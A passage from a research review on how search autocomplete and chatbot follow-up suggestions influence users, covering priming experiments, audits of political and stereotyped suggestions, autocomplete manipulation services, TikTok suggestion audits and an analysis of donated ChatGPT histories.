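None of these experiments randomly varied the follow-up suggestions in a live product and then measured what users believed, and no published trial seems to have done so. *MetaCues* (2026) comes fairly close. In its experiment, 146 Americans with some college education researched a topic with an AI search tool, with or without cues meant to encourage critical engagement. People who saw the cues had a higher click-through rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured how confident people were in their opinions, which is different from whether those opinions changed. The tool was a research system, and companies have mostly trained their own suggestions to get clicks rather than to make people think.

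The existing results do give some idea of how large a trial would need to be. In Leung and Urminsky's Google experiment, people who searched for the risks of caffeine rated it 0.92 points lower than people who searched for both benefits and risks, which is equivalent to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose that a suggested question about risks diverts 10 users in every 100 who would otherwise have asked a balanced question, and that merely reading it has no effect. The average change is then:

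*0.10 × 15 = 1.5 points*

Individual ratings in that experiment typically varied by about 25 points on the same scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 1.5 points, a trial would need about 4,300 people who see the suggestion and 4,300 who don't. That total is nearly as many people as Leung and Urminsky analysed in all 21 of their studies, but it is small for a company that already runs A/B tests on its suggestions. Such a company would only have to add a short survey of what users believe.

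## Experiments that use suggested questions to improve reasoning

Suggested questions can also help people reason, and a good one is quick to read and easy to ignore. In several experiments, questions and prompts written to encourage careful thinking led people to check better sources, mention more sides of an issue or catch more faulty arguments. Few of the researchers measured what people ended up believing, and there is little evidence that questions alone made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Some of the techniques also kept people using a chatbot for longer, which a company might want even if it didn't help them reason.

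### Adding "evidence" to the search suggestions

The experiment closest to ordinary autocomplete comes from Japan. In *Query Priming for Promoting Critical Web Search*, Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2019) replaced four of a search engine's eight suggestions with queries containing words people associate with careful thinkers, such as "evidence", "data" and "comparison". Someone looking up cinnamon and diabetes might see "diabetes cinnamon evidence" where the ordinary version suggested "diabetes cinnamon roll".

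The researchers had 118 people do eight searches with either the ordinary suggestions or the altered ones. Participants searched for answers to questions that had competing answers online, such as whether cinnamon helps with diabetes or who invented the light bulb. They then gave an answer and listed the pages they had based it on.

| | Ordinary suggestions | Altered suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Views of results pages, university graduates | 4.72 | 6.13 |
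| Views of results pages, other participants | 4.14 | 4.90 |
| Tasks where the evidence cited authoritative references, graduates | 49.6% | 61.1% |
| Tasks where the evidence cited authoritative references, others | 48.4% | 53.9% |

Graduates also made more searches and submitted more pages as evidence, while other participants did not. Yamamoto and Yamamoto think the words reminded graduates of skills they had learned at university. If so, these suggestions mainly help people who already have those skills.

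Query priming is named after priming, the idea that a word can change people's behaviour by bringing related ideas to mind. The researchers' example is a 1996 experiment in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, a result that others have failed to replicate. But query priming could work without any such effect, because a search that includes "evidence" brings up different pages. Some of the extra searching continued in two final tasks that had no suggestions, so people may have picked up a habit, at least for a few minutes. The researchers left it to later work to test whether people's answers became more accurate, and pointed out that someone can search more critically and still misjudge what they find.

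### Prompts for humility before a search

General advice to keep an open mind had less effect. In *From Potential to Practice*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024) tested three prompts meant to encourage intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's opinions may be wrong. The prompts were a short text about its benefits, a questionnaire about the reader's own humility, and both together. In a preliminary test with 240 people, they raised self-rated humility by 0.20 to 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.01 for an unrelated questionnaire.

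The main, preregistered experiment involved 299 people with strong views on topics such as vegetarianism and school uniforms. Among people who saw a prompt, 32% to 38% of the results they clicked supported their existing view, compared with 33% and 37% in two control groups. People who saw the prompts also did not search for longer or click on more results.

There may have been little bias to correct. The results alternated between supporting, opposing and neutral pages, so someone clicking at random would have chosen a supporting page about a third of the time. The sample was also too small to reliably detect effects below medium size. Still, the order of the results made a visible difference. Supporting pages received 41% of clicks when the top result was supporting and 26% when it was neutral.

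The humility prompts came before the search and gave no guidance on what to look for, whereas Yamamoto and Yamamoto's suggestions gave people a specific next step while they were searching. Rieger and colleagues likewise recommend building future prompts into the search itself. In their results, people described themselves as humbler but didn't search any differently, so self-reports may not reflect how people actually search.

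### Questions about an argument

A question can also direct someone's attention to a gap in an argument. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong, and some got the same kind of explanation rephrased as a question. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than either other group. They were also keener to check other sources, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

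This is the strongest result in favour of questions, because the experiment compared them with an explanation, not just with showing people nothing, and measured reasoning rather than clicks. But a question that made people suspicious of everything would also help them spot flawed statements, so it matters just as much whether they still accept sound ones.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, gives the example of a statement that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 equality bill was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. This is a good question about the logic, but it doesn't address the factual error. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the researchers ran their experiment. Someone could answer the question correctly and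 still believe that Britain had repealed the law.

Questions seem to help less when people are missing a fact. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. One style was Socratic questioning, which asked about missing evidence, but the largest gains in accuracy came from step-by-step explanations and direct answers. The researchers call the study exploratory, and each style had its own five claims, so some of the differences may be due to the claims. Still, the result makes sense, because questions alone can't give someone a fact they don't know, such as where a television series is set.

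### Questioning conspiracy beliefs

In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) measured participants' beliefs. Street epistemology means asking people, without arguing, how they arrived at their beliefs and how reliable that method is. The researchers surveyed 2,036 American adults, most of whom rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person, they picked a theory the person agreed with, preferably one rated close to 8.

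One group then discussed the theory with a chatbot that asked for their reasons and doubts but offered no facts. A second group wrote their doubts in a text box, and a third wrote their reasons for believing. Belief fell significantly in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with reflection. The researchers chose beliefs that people had just rated highly, and some of those ratings would have been higher than usual by chance. Ratings like these tend to drop the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose that the average rating across all theories is 4 and that first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.9. If the ratings are equally spread out both times, the expected second rating for a belief first rated 8 is:

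*4 + 0.9 × (8 − 4) = 7.6*

That is a fall of 0.4 points without any intervention. The experiment had no group that rated the same belief twice and did something unrelated in between, so it is unclear how much of the real fall would have happened anyway. This matters because even people who listed reasons *for* their belief became less sure of it. Meyer and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people overestimate how well they can explain things and notice this when they try.

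If reflection did cause the change, it affected more than false beliefs. A separate group wrote down their doubts about ordinary claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell by about as much. People most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere showed no significant change, and neither did those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate.

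Chatbots that supply facts have had better results. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs. They removed possible causes one at a time, for example by telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds, halving the length of its replies, or replacing the conversation with a single message. The AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs after each of these changes. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or arguments.

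That version still told people their theory was false, so it wasn't a chatbot that only asks questions, and nobody has compared the two approaches directly. But if facts account for most of the change in belief, a suggested question will probably improve beliefs mainly by leading to a good answer. This fits the search experiments, where what people read mattered more than the wording of the query.

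### Asking users about themselves

Some questions improve a chatbot's answer by prompting the user to supply missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* cites research in which chatbots assessed medical cases well from full written descriptions, but less than half as well when members of the public acted out the same cases, largely because people left out important details.

In the main experiment of *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 130 people asked two Google chatbots, in random order, about their own health. One only gave answers, while the other also asked questions, such as whether the user had recently had an infection or surgery, and showed its best answer so far in a side column. People found the second chatbot more helpful and more relevant to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future.

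Conversations with the chatbot that asked for context averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69. All of the increase came from people who wanted to know what was causing their symptoms, whose conversations averaged 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. Conversations about other health questions were shorter, at 3.43 turns compared with 4.44, though this difference was not statistically significant. A chatbot that asked questions just to keep people talking would probably have lengthened both kinds of conversation.

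The two chatbots also had different layouts, which may explain part of the difference in ratings. More importantly, the researchers measured satisfaction and conversation length, but not whether people got a more accurate idea of what was wrong with them.

### Answers that end on a cliffhanger

*Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) describes a test of a chatbot that uses cliffhangers, as television series do to get viewers to watch the next episode. Cliffhangers rely on people's urge to finish a task they have started. Of 300 people recruited in Japan, 282 remained in the analysis. Participants imagined that their city was about to decide on a policy and would interview them about it. They used a chatbot to research three such topics and wrote down their opinion on each, with reasons.

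The experiment randomly assigned people to one of four chatbots based on GPT-3.5. All four gave the same overview of the topic. One gave only this overview, and another added a one-line summary of a supporter's view and an opponent's view. A third hinted that certain people would be in favour "for one reason or another" and others against, without giving the reasons. The fourth added links that people could click to see those reasons.

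| What followed the first answer | Time per topic | Questions asked | Share of known perspectives in the written opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 567 seconds | 3.56 | 42.1% |
| Both views, stated briefly | 532 seconds | 3.54 | 47.1% |
| A hint that both views exist | 680 seconds | 4.27 | 47.0% |
| A hint with links | 574 seconds | 4.96 | No significant gain over nothing |

Compared with the plain chatbot, the hint led people to spend 20% longer, ask 20% more questions and write longer opinions that covered more perspectives. All four differences were statistically significant. The hint produced these benefits with only two vague sentences, shown once per topic.

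The perspective scores for hinting and telling were almost identical, and people who were told both views took 148 fewer seconds. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that withholding the views raised people's scores. The paper nonetheless concludes that hinting works better than telling, because the chatbot that stated both views did not differ significantly from the plain one. Hinting may have helped in other ways. When asked how they had formed their opinions, 62.8% of people who saw the hint described considering several perspectives, compared with 52.1% of those who were told.

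Of the features tested in these experiments, the links are the most similar to commercial follow-up suggestions. On average, people clicked 3.55 links per topic and typed 2.04 questions of their own. These add up to 5.59, more than the reported total of 4.96, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The links seem to have replaced many questions that people would otherwise have typed, and the extra questions didn't clearly broaden their opinions. One participant described choosing a side first and then using the chatbot to find support for it.

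### When a prompt for reflection becomes a way to prolong use

An unfinished hint makes people curious even when the missing part isn't worth knowing. ChatGPT's "I can tell you three things that…" worked much like the hint in the Japanese experiment. If a company ran that experiment as an A/B test and measured only time spent and questions asked, the hint would look like a success even if nobody's opinion had improved.

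Suggested questions differ in whose goal they serve. In the cliffhanger experiment, the researchers required participants to explain their opinion to the city, and looking into both sides helped with that task. In the health study, people brought their own questions. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided which belief to question, and they warn that someone else could use the same method to weaken true beliefs. A company that wants longer conversations has a goal that the user may not share.

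What the question leads to also matters. The hint mentioned both supporters and opponents, and a word like "evidence" doesn't favour either answer. If the hint had mentioned only opponents, the same curiosity would have drawn people towards one side. The chatbot could also have easily stated the opinions instead of hinting at them, since they had been prepared in advance. The health chatbot, by contrast, had to ask to find out about a user's recent surgery.

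Time spent and the number of questions asked can't distinguish the two purposes, because they increase in both cases. Users' ratings can't reliably distinguish them either. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, people most liked advice that offered plausible but tangential context, but another style helped their accuracy more. A more informative comparison is with a chatbot that states the same information outright, as one version in the cliffhanger experiment did. If people who get the hint do no better than people who are told, the extra time doesn't benefit them unless finding the information themselves helps them remember or use it later. The experiment didn't test this, because it ended when people submitted their opinions.

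## Audits of bias in search autocomplete

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the questions themselves or chose which suggestions people saw. To find out whether companies' own suggestions are slanted, researchers use audits, which are systematic tests of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. Auditors of autocomplete enter names or topics, collect the suggestions that appear and look for patterns, usually without access to the search logs behind the suggestions. They have found many offensive and false suggestions. Average differences between groups, such as male and female politicians, have been fairly small and have varied with the method. None of these audits measured whether suggestions changed anyone's beliefs.

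### German politicians on three search engines

The 2016 dispute over search suggestions about Hillary Clinton rested on a few screenshots. Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues collected far more data for *An investigation of biases in web search engine query suggestions* (2019). Twice a day for four months before Germany's 2017 federal election, their software entered the names of 629 members of parliament into Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. It gathered more than 10,000 different suggestions, of which only 85 appeared on all three. The overlap may be so small partly because the researchers used English settings for DuckDuckGo and German ones for the others.

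The researchers converted each suggested word into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar contexts. A clustering program then sorted the words into three groups. One was about politics and economics ("minister", "Middle East policy"), one was personal and emotional ("wife", "pregnant"), and one contained place names. The sorting was rough; for example, the personal group included "airplane".

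Bonart and colleagues then calculated what share of each politician's suggestions fell into each group and compared politicians by gender, age, party and home state. With the other characteristics held constant, the share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points lower for men than for women. For a 40-year-old woman from Baden-Württemberg in the centre-right CDU, their model predicts that 27.3% of suggestions will be personal, compared with 24.9% for an otherwise identical man. That difference amounts to about a quarter of one suggestion in a list of ten.

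Younger politicians also had more personal suggestions, by about two points for every ten years of age. Green politicians had 3.9 points more than CDU politicians. Together, these characteristics explained only about 6% of the variation between politicians. Bonart and colleagues detected no gender or party difference in political suggestions.

Their method gave a suggestion that appeared once in tenth place the same weight as one that stayed at the top for four months. Haak and Schaer (2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, gave more weight to the suggestions users were most likely to notice. For each position *i* in a politician's list, they calculated *P(i)*, the share of suggestions shown there that were about a given topic. They then added up the ten positions:

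*topic score = Σ (2^P(i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1)*

A topic gets 1 point for always filling first place, 0.63 for always filling second, and 0.29 for always filling tenth.

Haak and Schaer applied this weighting to 34 months of suggestions, with full information on 1,227 politicians. Women scored 0.49 for political and economic suggestions, compared with 0.70 for men, and these suggestions appeared about one place lower in women's lists. They detected no gender difference in personal suggestions, the only category in which the earlier audit had found one. The new weighting may not explain this change, because the researchers also covered a longer period, added politicians and changed how they processed phrases.

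Politicians from both the Greens and the far-right AfD had higher personal scores and lower political scores than CDU politicians, so party differences didn't follow a simple left-right pattern.

### Following suggestions down the tree

Someone who clicks an autocomplete suggestion and then edits the search will see suggestions that weren't in the first list of ten. *Auditing autocomplete* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presented a method called recursive algorithm interrogation, which collects these later suggestions as well. The auditor enters a name, collects the suggestions, enters each one as a new search, and repeats this to a chosen depth, producing a tree of suggestions.

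Suppose an auditor enters the name of an invented politician, Ada Brandt, and gets four suggestions. Entering each of those produces the second level:

- **ada brandt age:** no further suggestions
- **ada brandt husband:** "ada brandt husband job"
- **ada brandt housing plan:** "ada brandt housing plan cost", "ada brandt housing plan vote" and "ada brandt housing plan critics"
- **willy brandt:** suggestions about the former German chancellor

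The auditor removes "willy brandt" and everything below it, because those suggestions are about someone else. Of the remaining suggestions, one of the three at the first level is political (33%), compared with four of the seven in the whole tree (57%). The politician's suggestions therefore look mostly personal by the first count and mostly political by the second.

Real suggestion trees can get much further from the original search. In an example that Robertson and colleagues published with their software, the suggestions for "abortion" included "abortion movie". Within 14 minutes the program was looking up "cast of unplanned wedding", apparently because *Unplanned* is the title of an anti-abortion film.

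In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) built trees of search suggestions up to eight levels deep for 55 leading German politicians. They added each letter from a to z to every name, which raised the maximum number of first-level suggestions per name from 10 to 270. Over two days in February 2022, they collected 21,407 suggestions from Google. This time, women had a larger share of political suggestions than men.

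| | Bonart and colleagues, 2019 | Haak and Schaer, 2021 | Haak and Schaer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 629 | 1,227 | 55 |
| Suggestions counted | First list, all weighted equally | First list, weighted by position and frequency | Up to eight levels |
| Political suggestions for women | No clear difference | Fewer, and lower in the list | More |
| Personal suggestions for women | Slightly more | No clear difference | No clear difference |

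The 2022 result conflicts only with Haak and Schaer's own 2021 result. They describe it as the opposite of both earlier results, but Bonart and colleagues found no significant gender difference in political suggestions. Haak and Schaer think bias may differ between the first list and the deeper levels, as it does for Ada Brandt. That is possible, but the sample had only 20 women, and the gender comparison did not adjust for the politicians' jobs. Current ministers also had more political suggestions, so the gender gap could partly reflect which women and men were ministers at the time.

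A tree also gives equal weight to suggestions that few people reach. Haak and Schaer had weighted positions in the first list by visibility, but they couldn't do the same for the deeper levels because they had no data on how often users see them.

### Scoring bias with a language model

Sorting suggestions by topic doesn't show whether they are slanted, since "housing plan vote" and "housing plan disaster" could both count as political. Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, used a version of GPT-4 to rate 9,057 suggestions from Google and Bing on a scale from 0 (not biased) to 100 (very biased). The suggestions covered 20 topics in American politics. The model used only a few distinct scores, and 81% of its ratings were 0 or 10, so the researchers used the ratings only to pick out suggestions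 that might be biased. These made up 21% of Bing's suggestions and 17% of Google's.

To rank those 1,729 suggestions, they showed the model two at a time and asked which was more biased. They turned its 6,916 answers into scores with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Every suggestion starts at 1,200 points. If two suggestions have ratings *R₁* and *R₂*, the expected chance that the model picks the first is:

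*E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))*

After each comparison, the first suggestion's rating changes by 16 × (result − *E*), where the result is 1 if the model picked it and 0 if not. Between two new suggestions, *E* is 0.5, so the one the model picks gains 8 points and the other loses 8. Unexpected results change the ratings more. If a suggestion rated 1,200 beats one rated 1,300, it gains about 10 points, whereas the higher-rated one would have gained only about 6 for winning.

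The ten highest-scoring suggestions included "feminism killed socialism" and "democrats say men can get pregnant". Google and Bing had similar average scores on most topics, but Bing scored higher on "Republicans" and "Democrats".

A high score doesn't necessarily mean a political slant, because the model's instructions also covered insults, false information and whether a child should read the text. A crude joke and a partisan claim could get the same score. The score also doesn't show which side a suggestion favours. The researchers looked through the ranking and broadly agreed with it, but they didn't compare it with independent human ratings of bias. They compared the model's ratings with people's only on a different task, judging how simple a text is, and found good agreement.

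Haak later applied this approach to about 47,000 different suggestions for the names of 352 US politicians. Bruns (2025) summarised the results in the conference report *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions*. Biased suggestions were somewhat more common on Google, but those on Bing scored higher for bias on average. On both search engines, biased suggestions tended to appear further down the list. Republicans and younger politicians attracted more of them, as did famous politicians on Google. The overall patterns stayed the same when Haak used different language models, so they are less likely to come from the quirks of one model, although the models could share a bias.

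During the 2024 US election, Donald Trump claimed that Google's autocomplete favoured Kamala Harris. A large audit from that election doesn't test his claim, because it covered search results, not suggestions. *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* (Bruns, 2026) describes how Mykola Makhortykh and his colleagues used automated accounts in several US locations to collect about 305,000 results from Google and Bing. Searches on Democratic topics brought up left-leaning sources, and searches on Republican topics brought up right-leaning ones. Except in Google's news box, the search terms affected the results more than factors the search engines control. This fits the idea that suggestions matter because they change what people search for. But the searches were mostly politicians' names, so the audit doesn't show how much adding a word such as "scandal" changes the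 results.

### Insults, falsehoods and stereotypes

Some suggestions are objectionable by almost any standard, so auditors can find them without comparing groups. *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) describes a test in which AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, entered phrases such as "the French are" and "Angela Merkel is" into four search engines in three languages. The 5,365 suggestions included almost one slanderous or demeaning suggestion per query and one false statement for every two queries. Yahoo returned by far the most of these suggestions.

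Bing seemed to do well at avoiding slanderous suggestions, but it was so slow that some suggestions may never have appeared in the browser. When suggestions did appear, Bing showed more slanderous ones than Google. An auditor who counts a query with no suggestions as free of slander can therefore rank search engines in the wrong order.

These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because phrases like "the French are" invite sweeping statements, almost regardless of the subject. When Robertson and colleagues used software to enter "geese are" into Google in 2019, it suggested "evil", "mean" and "jerks".

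Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They found that the search engines heavily filtered suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and nationalities, but filtered those about age and gender less. Completions that got through included "why are women so controlling" and "why are men so shallow". Yahoo was the most permissive, with suggestions such as "why are Jews so cheap". This pattern suggests that companies have concentrated on certain groups, perhaps those that bring the most complaints or legal risk.

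Filters can also miss suggestions that are harmful only in context. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) varied what a user had typed, what the user might have wanted and which suggestions appeared, then asked people to judge the suggestions. Some were problematic on their own and others only as completions of a particular search. The word "fraud" is harmless after "credit card" but not after "bipolar disorder is". The second example comes from *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* by Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020), who worked at Microsoft, the owner of Bing. They note that there is no standard definition of a problematic suggestion. Two auditors could therefore find different numbers of problematic suggestions in the same list.

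### Outsiders who game autocomplete

Search engines base suggestions largely on what people search for, so someone who submits enough fake searches can plant a suggestion. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, found businesses that sell this as a service. One gave its customers code to put on their websites. The code made each visitor's browser search for the promoted phrases automatically. The researchers found it on about 10,000 sites.

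To measure how common fake suggestions were, Wang and colleagues collected 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Their software first looked for suggestions whose meaning didn't fit the search. For example, people who typed "online backup free download" into Google in May 2017 saw the name of an obscure program that installed adware. The software then searched for the suggestions that looked suspicious, only about 1% of the total, and checked the results. A fake suggestion often leads to few relevant pages, because faking searches is easier than filling the web with convincing content.

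The software identified more than 383,000 manipulated suggestions. At least 0.48% of the Google suggestions it checked were manipulated, or about one in 200. Manipulated suggestions typically lasted 34 days, and at least a fifth promoted things such as gambling or malware. Wang and colleagues had trouble confirming individual cases because only the search companies have the logs that would show where the searches came from.

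This method is best at catching adverts for products that have little to do with the search. It would probably miss a campaign to add "corrupt" to a politician's name, because the word fits the subject and would bring up plenty of real pages. Hazen and colleagues report that rare searches are especially easy to manipulate because few genuine searches compete with the fake ones, so suggestions about a little-known local candidate may be easier to manipulate than those about a president.

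People can also plant suggestions for causes they believe in. During the 2024 Super Bowl halftime show, TikTok users posted comments saying that the Palestinian journalists Bisan Owda and Motaz Azaiza would do a great job performing. TikTok then began suggesting the search "Bisan and Motaz NFL" (Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues, *TikTok Search Recommendations*, 2025).

### TikTok and chatbots

TikTok suggests searches while people watch videos, so its suggestions can reach people who hadn't planned to search. Annabell and colleagues looked at 110 videos by the ten most-followed Dutch influencers and collected 259 suggestions. Many invited speculation about the influencers' private lives. On one day, 18 of the 23 suggestions on one woman's videos were about her relationships, although the videos didn't mention her current or past partner. Under two videos by NikkieTutorials, a transgender influencer,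 TikTok suggested "Nikki as a boy", which a filter that checks only for offensive words would miss.

AI Forensics' *Analyzing TikTok's "Others Searched For" Feature* examines what TikTok suggested when people searched for any of nine German political parties before an election in 2024. Researchers collected suggestions twice a day for four weeks and sorted 254 of them by hand. A quarter of these pointed to a different party, most often the AfD. Someone who searched for the Greens, for example, might see a suggestion for the latest speech by Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders. This is fairly strong evidence that the suggestions could divert users from the party they had looked up, but not that TikTok favoured the AfD. If AfD videos were unusually popular, a system trained to get clicks could produce the same pattern.

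NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022) compared search suggestions on TikTok and Google. For "covid vaccine", TikTok suggested "covid vaccine injury" and "covid vaccine exposed", while Google suggested "walk-in covid vaccine" and "types of covid vaccines". Like the invented question about Prevnar's side effects, TikTok's suggestions presuppose something bad about the vaccine. This is only one search, though, and NewsGuard may have picked it because the contrast was sharp.

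In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up seven TikTok accounts in Britain, posing as 13-year-olds and using phones with no search history. The accounts received "highly sexualized" search suggestions, as Nicolaci da Costa reported in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says*. Because the accounts were new, TikTok couldn't have based these suggestions on the users' past searches.

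Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of chatbots' follow-up suggestions. Auditors could click every suggestion and collect the next ones, as they do with autocomplete. With three suggestions per answer, four rounds would produce 120 suggestions, and these might differ if the auditors repeated the conversation. They would also have to read each answer to judge whether the suggestions below it left out something important.

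### What counts as biased

Auditors can't call a suggestion biased without a baseline, which is an idea of what an unbiased system would have shown. Suppose 3% of searches for candidate A and 1% of those for candidate B include the word "fraud", but a court has convicted B of fraud and A has done nothing wrong. A search engine that suggests any word found in at least 2% of searches for a candidate would suggest "fraud" only for A. One that allows only accurate suggestions would show it only for B. One that treats the candidates equally would show it for both or neither. An auditor who used any one of these policies as the baseline would find the other two biased.

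The audits of German politicians counted any difference between groups as bias. By that standard, Google is biased because it shows more political suggestions for current ministers than for other politicians, even though people probably have more political questions about ministers, who run government departments. A gender difference is harder to justify, although it too could reflect what people search for.

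*Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (Pradel, Haak and colleagues, 2024) uses changes in Google's suggestions as a sign of public interest. The researchers collected 46.6 million suggestions for 793 politicians in ten countries. After Angela Merkel trembled at a public event in June 2019, suggestions about her health appeared in Germany and France but not in Portugal. The lists also changed more often for female politicians, which the researchers interpret as greater interest in them, though an auditor who takes equal treatment as the baseline could describe the same pattern as gender bias.

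Auditors also can't tell from suggestions alone what caused them. If more of the suggestions for women than for men are personal, users may search more often for women's private lives, the company may filter men's suggestions more strictly, or the system may amplify a small difference in what people search for, because each click on a suggestion counts as another search. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google in 2012 over suggestions linking her name to prostitution. Haak and Schaer describe how the publicity led even more people to search for and click on those suggestions.

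In the court cases that AlgorithmWatch reviewed, Google argued that its suggestions came automatically from users' behaviour and were outside its control. Most judges disagreed, pointing out that the company could remove pornographic suggestions. Both users and filters affect what appears, and a company could separate their effects by comparing its logs of common searches with the suggestions it shows. Outsiders can't do this, and companies keep their filters secret partly to stop people from getting around them. In interviews described in *Users perspectives on content moderation of web search autocomplete suggestions* (Information Matters, 2026), users said they wanted to see the sources behind each suggestion.

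Even with full access to the logs, auditors would learn only what people saw and clicked. They would still need a randomised experiment to find out whether TikTok's suggestions about COVID vaccines make people more afraid of vaccination than Google's do.

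## Records of real chatbot conversations and interviews with users

Records of real chatbot conversations show how people respond to suggestions, whereas audits show only which suggestions appear. In chat histories donated by 300 ChatGPT users, conversations in which people followed a suggestion became much more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In interviews, users have said they want more control over suggestions. None of these studies measured whether suggestions changed what people believed.

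### Chat histories from 300 people

Karnam and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants requested their chat histories from OpenAI, using the right of access in the EU's data protection law, and shared them with the researchers for $5. The histories run from December 2022 to January 2026 and contain about 138,000 conversations. The analysis covers about 756,000 of the 825,000 turns, mainly because too few participants were active at the beginning and end of the period.

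Most participants probably had these conversations without expecting researchers to read them, which is an advantage over logs from services that tell users in advance that their conversations will be shared. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify, and 60% said they preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. Casual users may respond to suggestions differently.

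The researchers used GPT-4o to label each turn. They gave it ChatGPT's message, the user's reply, and a statement that the user had accepted a proposed follow-up or supplied information ChatGPT had asked for. GPT-4o judged whether the exchange supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither.

Suppose ChatGPT explains what the Prevnar vaccine does and ends with "Would you like to know who should get it?" If the user replies "yes", the turn counts as followed. If the user asks about the price instead, the turn counts as not followed, even though the user hasn't refused the suggestion. An answer that ends without a question or request counts as having no suggestion.

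| | Share of turns | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User followed a suggestion | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| ChatGPT made a suggestion, but the user did not follow it | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| No suggestion | 57.1% | 39.7% |

A conversation goes in the first row if the user followed at least one suggestion, and in the second if the user followed none of those ChatGPT made. When there was a suggestion, users followed it in this share of turns:

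*18.3 / (18.3 + 24.6) ≈ 43%*

Many of these replies have little to do with steering. If someone asks for a running plan and ChatGPT asks how far they can run now, answering counts as following a suggestion. *Towards Better Health Conversations* kept answers to the chatbot's questions separate from requests for more detail, moves to a related topic and questions about next steps. Karnam and colleagues' labels don't make this distinction, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT led people to a new question.

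The labels also contain many errors. Two researchers labelled 262 turns by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and GPT-4o's labels were 75% accurate when checked against theirs. The paper doesn't report which labels GPT-4o confused. The true follow rate would be 31% if 5% of all turns belonged in the second row of the table instead of the first, and 54% if the error went the other way.

Suggestions that ended a conversation are also missing, because the researchers excluded conversations with only one turn and the last answer in a longer conversation has no reply to label. Conversations averaged six turns. If all of them had exactly six, and the last answer was as likely as any other to contain a suggestion, counting those final suggestions as not followed would lower the rate from 43% to 36%.

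### The increase after GPT-4o

Karnam and colleagues report that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% afterwards. The size of the increase is uncertain, because they also say that most conversations contained no suggestions throughout. Both statements can be true only if users followed at least one suggestion in nearly every conversation that had any, but users ignored every suggestion in 30.2% of conversations overall. One of the statements may describe turns rather than conversations.

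Even a large increase wouldn't necessarily mean that people had become easier to steer. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, ChatGPT made suggestions more often after the change, so people who accepted the same proportion as before would have followed more of them. Longer conversations also give people more chances to follow at least one. If users follow a suggestion in 5% of turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chances for conversations of four and twelve turns are:

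*4 turns: 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%*

*12 turns: 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%*

People also used ChatGPT for different things on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower, and the share of role-play was 186% higher. Someone playing a role may go along with the chatbot's ideas as part of the game.

Conversations in which users followed suggestions grew longer after GPT-4o, and the researchers think that following suggestions encourages users to continue. Another possible explanation is that people who already want a long conversation are more willing to accept an offer to continue. OpenAI could test this by turning off closing offers for a random group of users and comparing the length of their conversations with other users'.

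How often users followed suggestions seemed to depend on how they were using ChatGPT. They followed at least one suggestion in 42.3% of conversations where they used it as a companion, often for role-play or mental health. The figure was 34.4% when they used it as an assistant, for tasks such as drafting emails, and 25.3% when they used it as an advisor, most often on health and finance. In another 55.6% of advisor conversations, ChatGPT made suggestions but users followed none of them.

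This would be mildly reassuring, since a diverted question about health or money could do more damage than one about an email. But the differences between the three uses are uncertain. No mix of them would produce the overall shares in the table, perhaps because a single conversation can involve more than one use.

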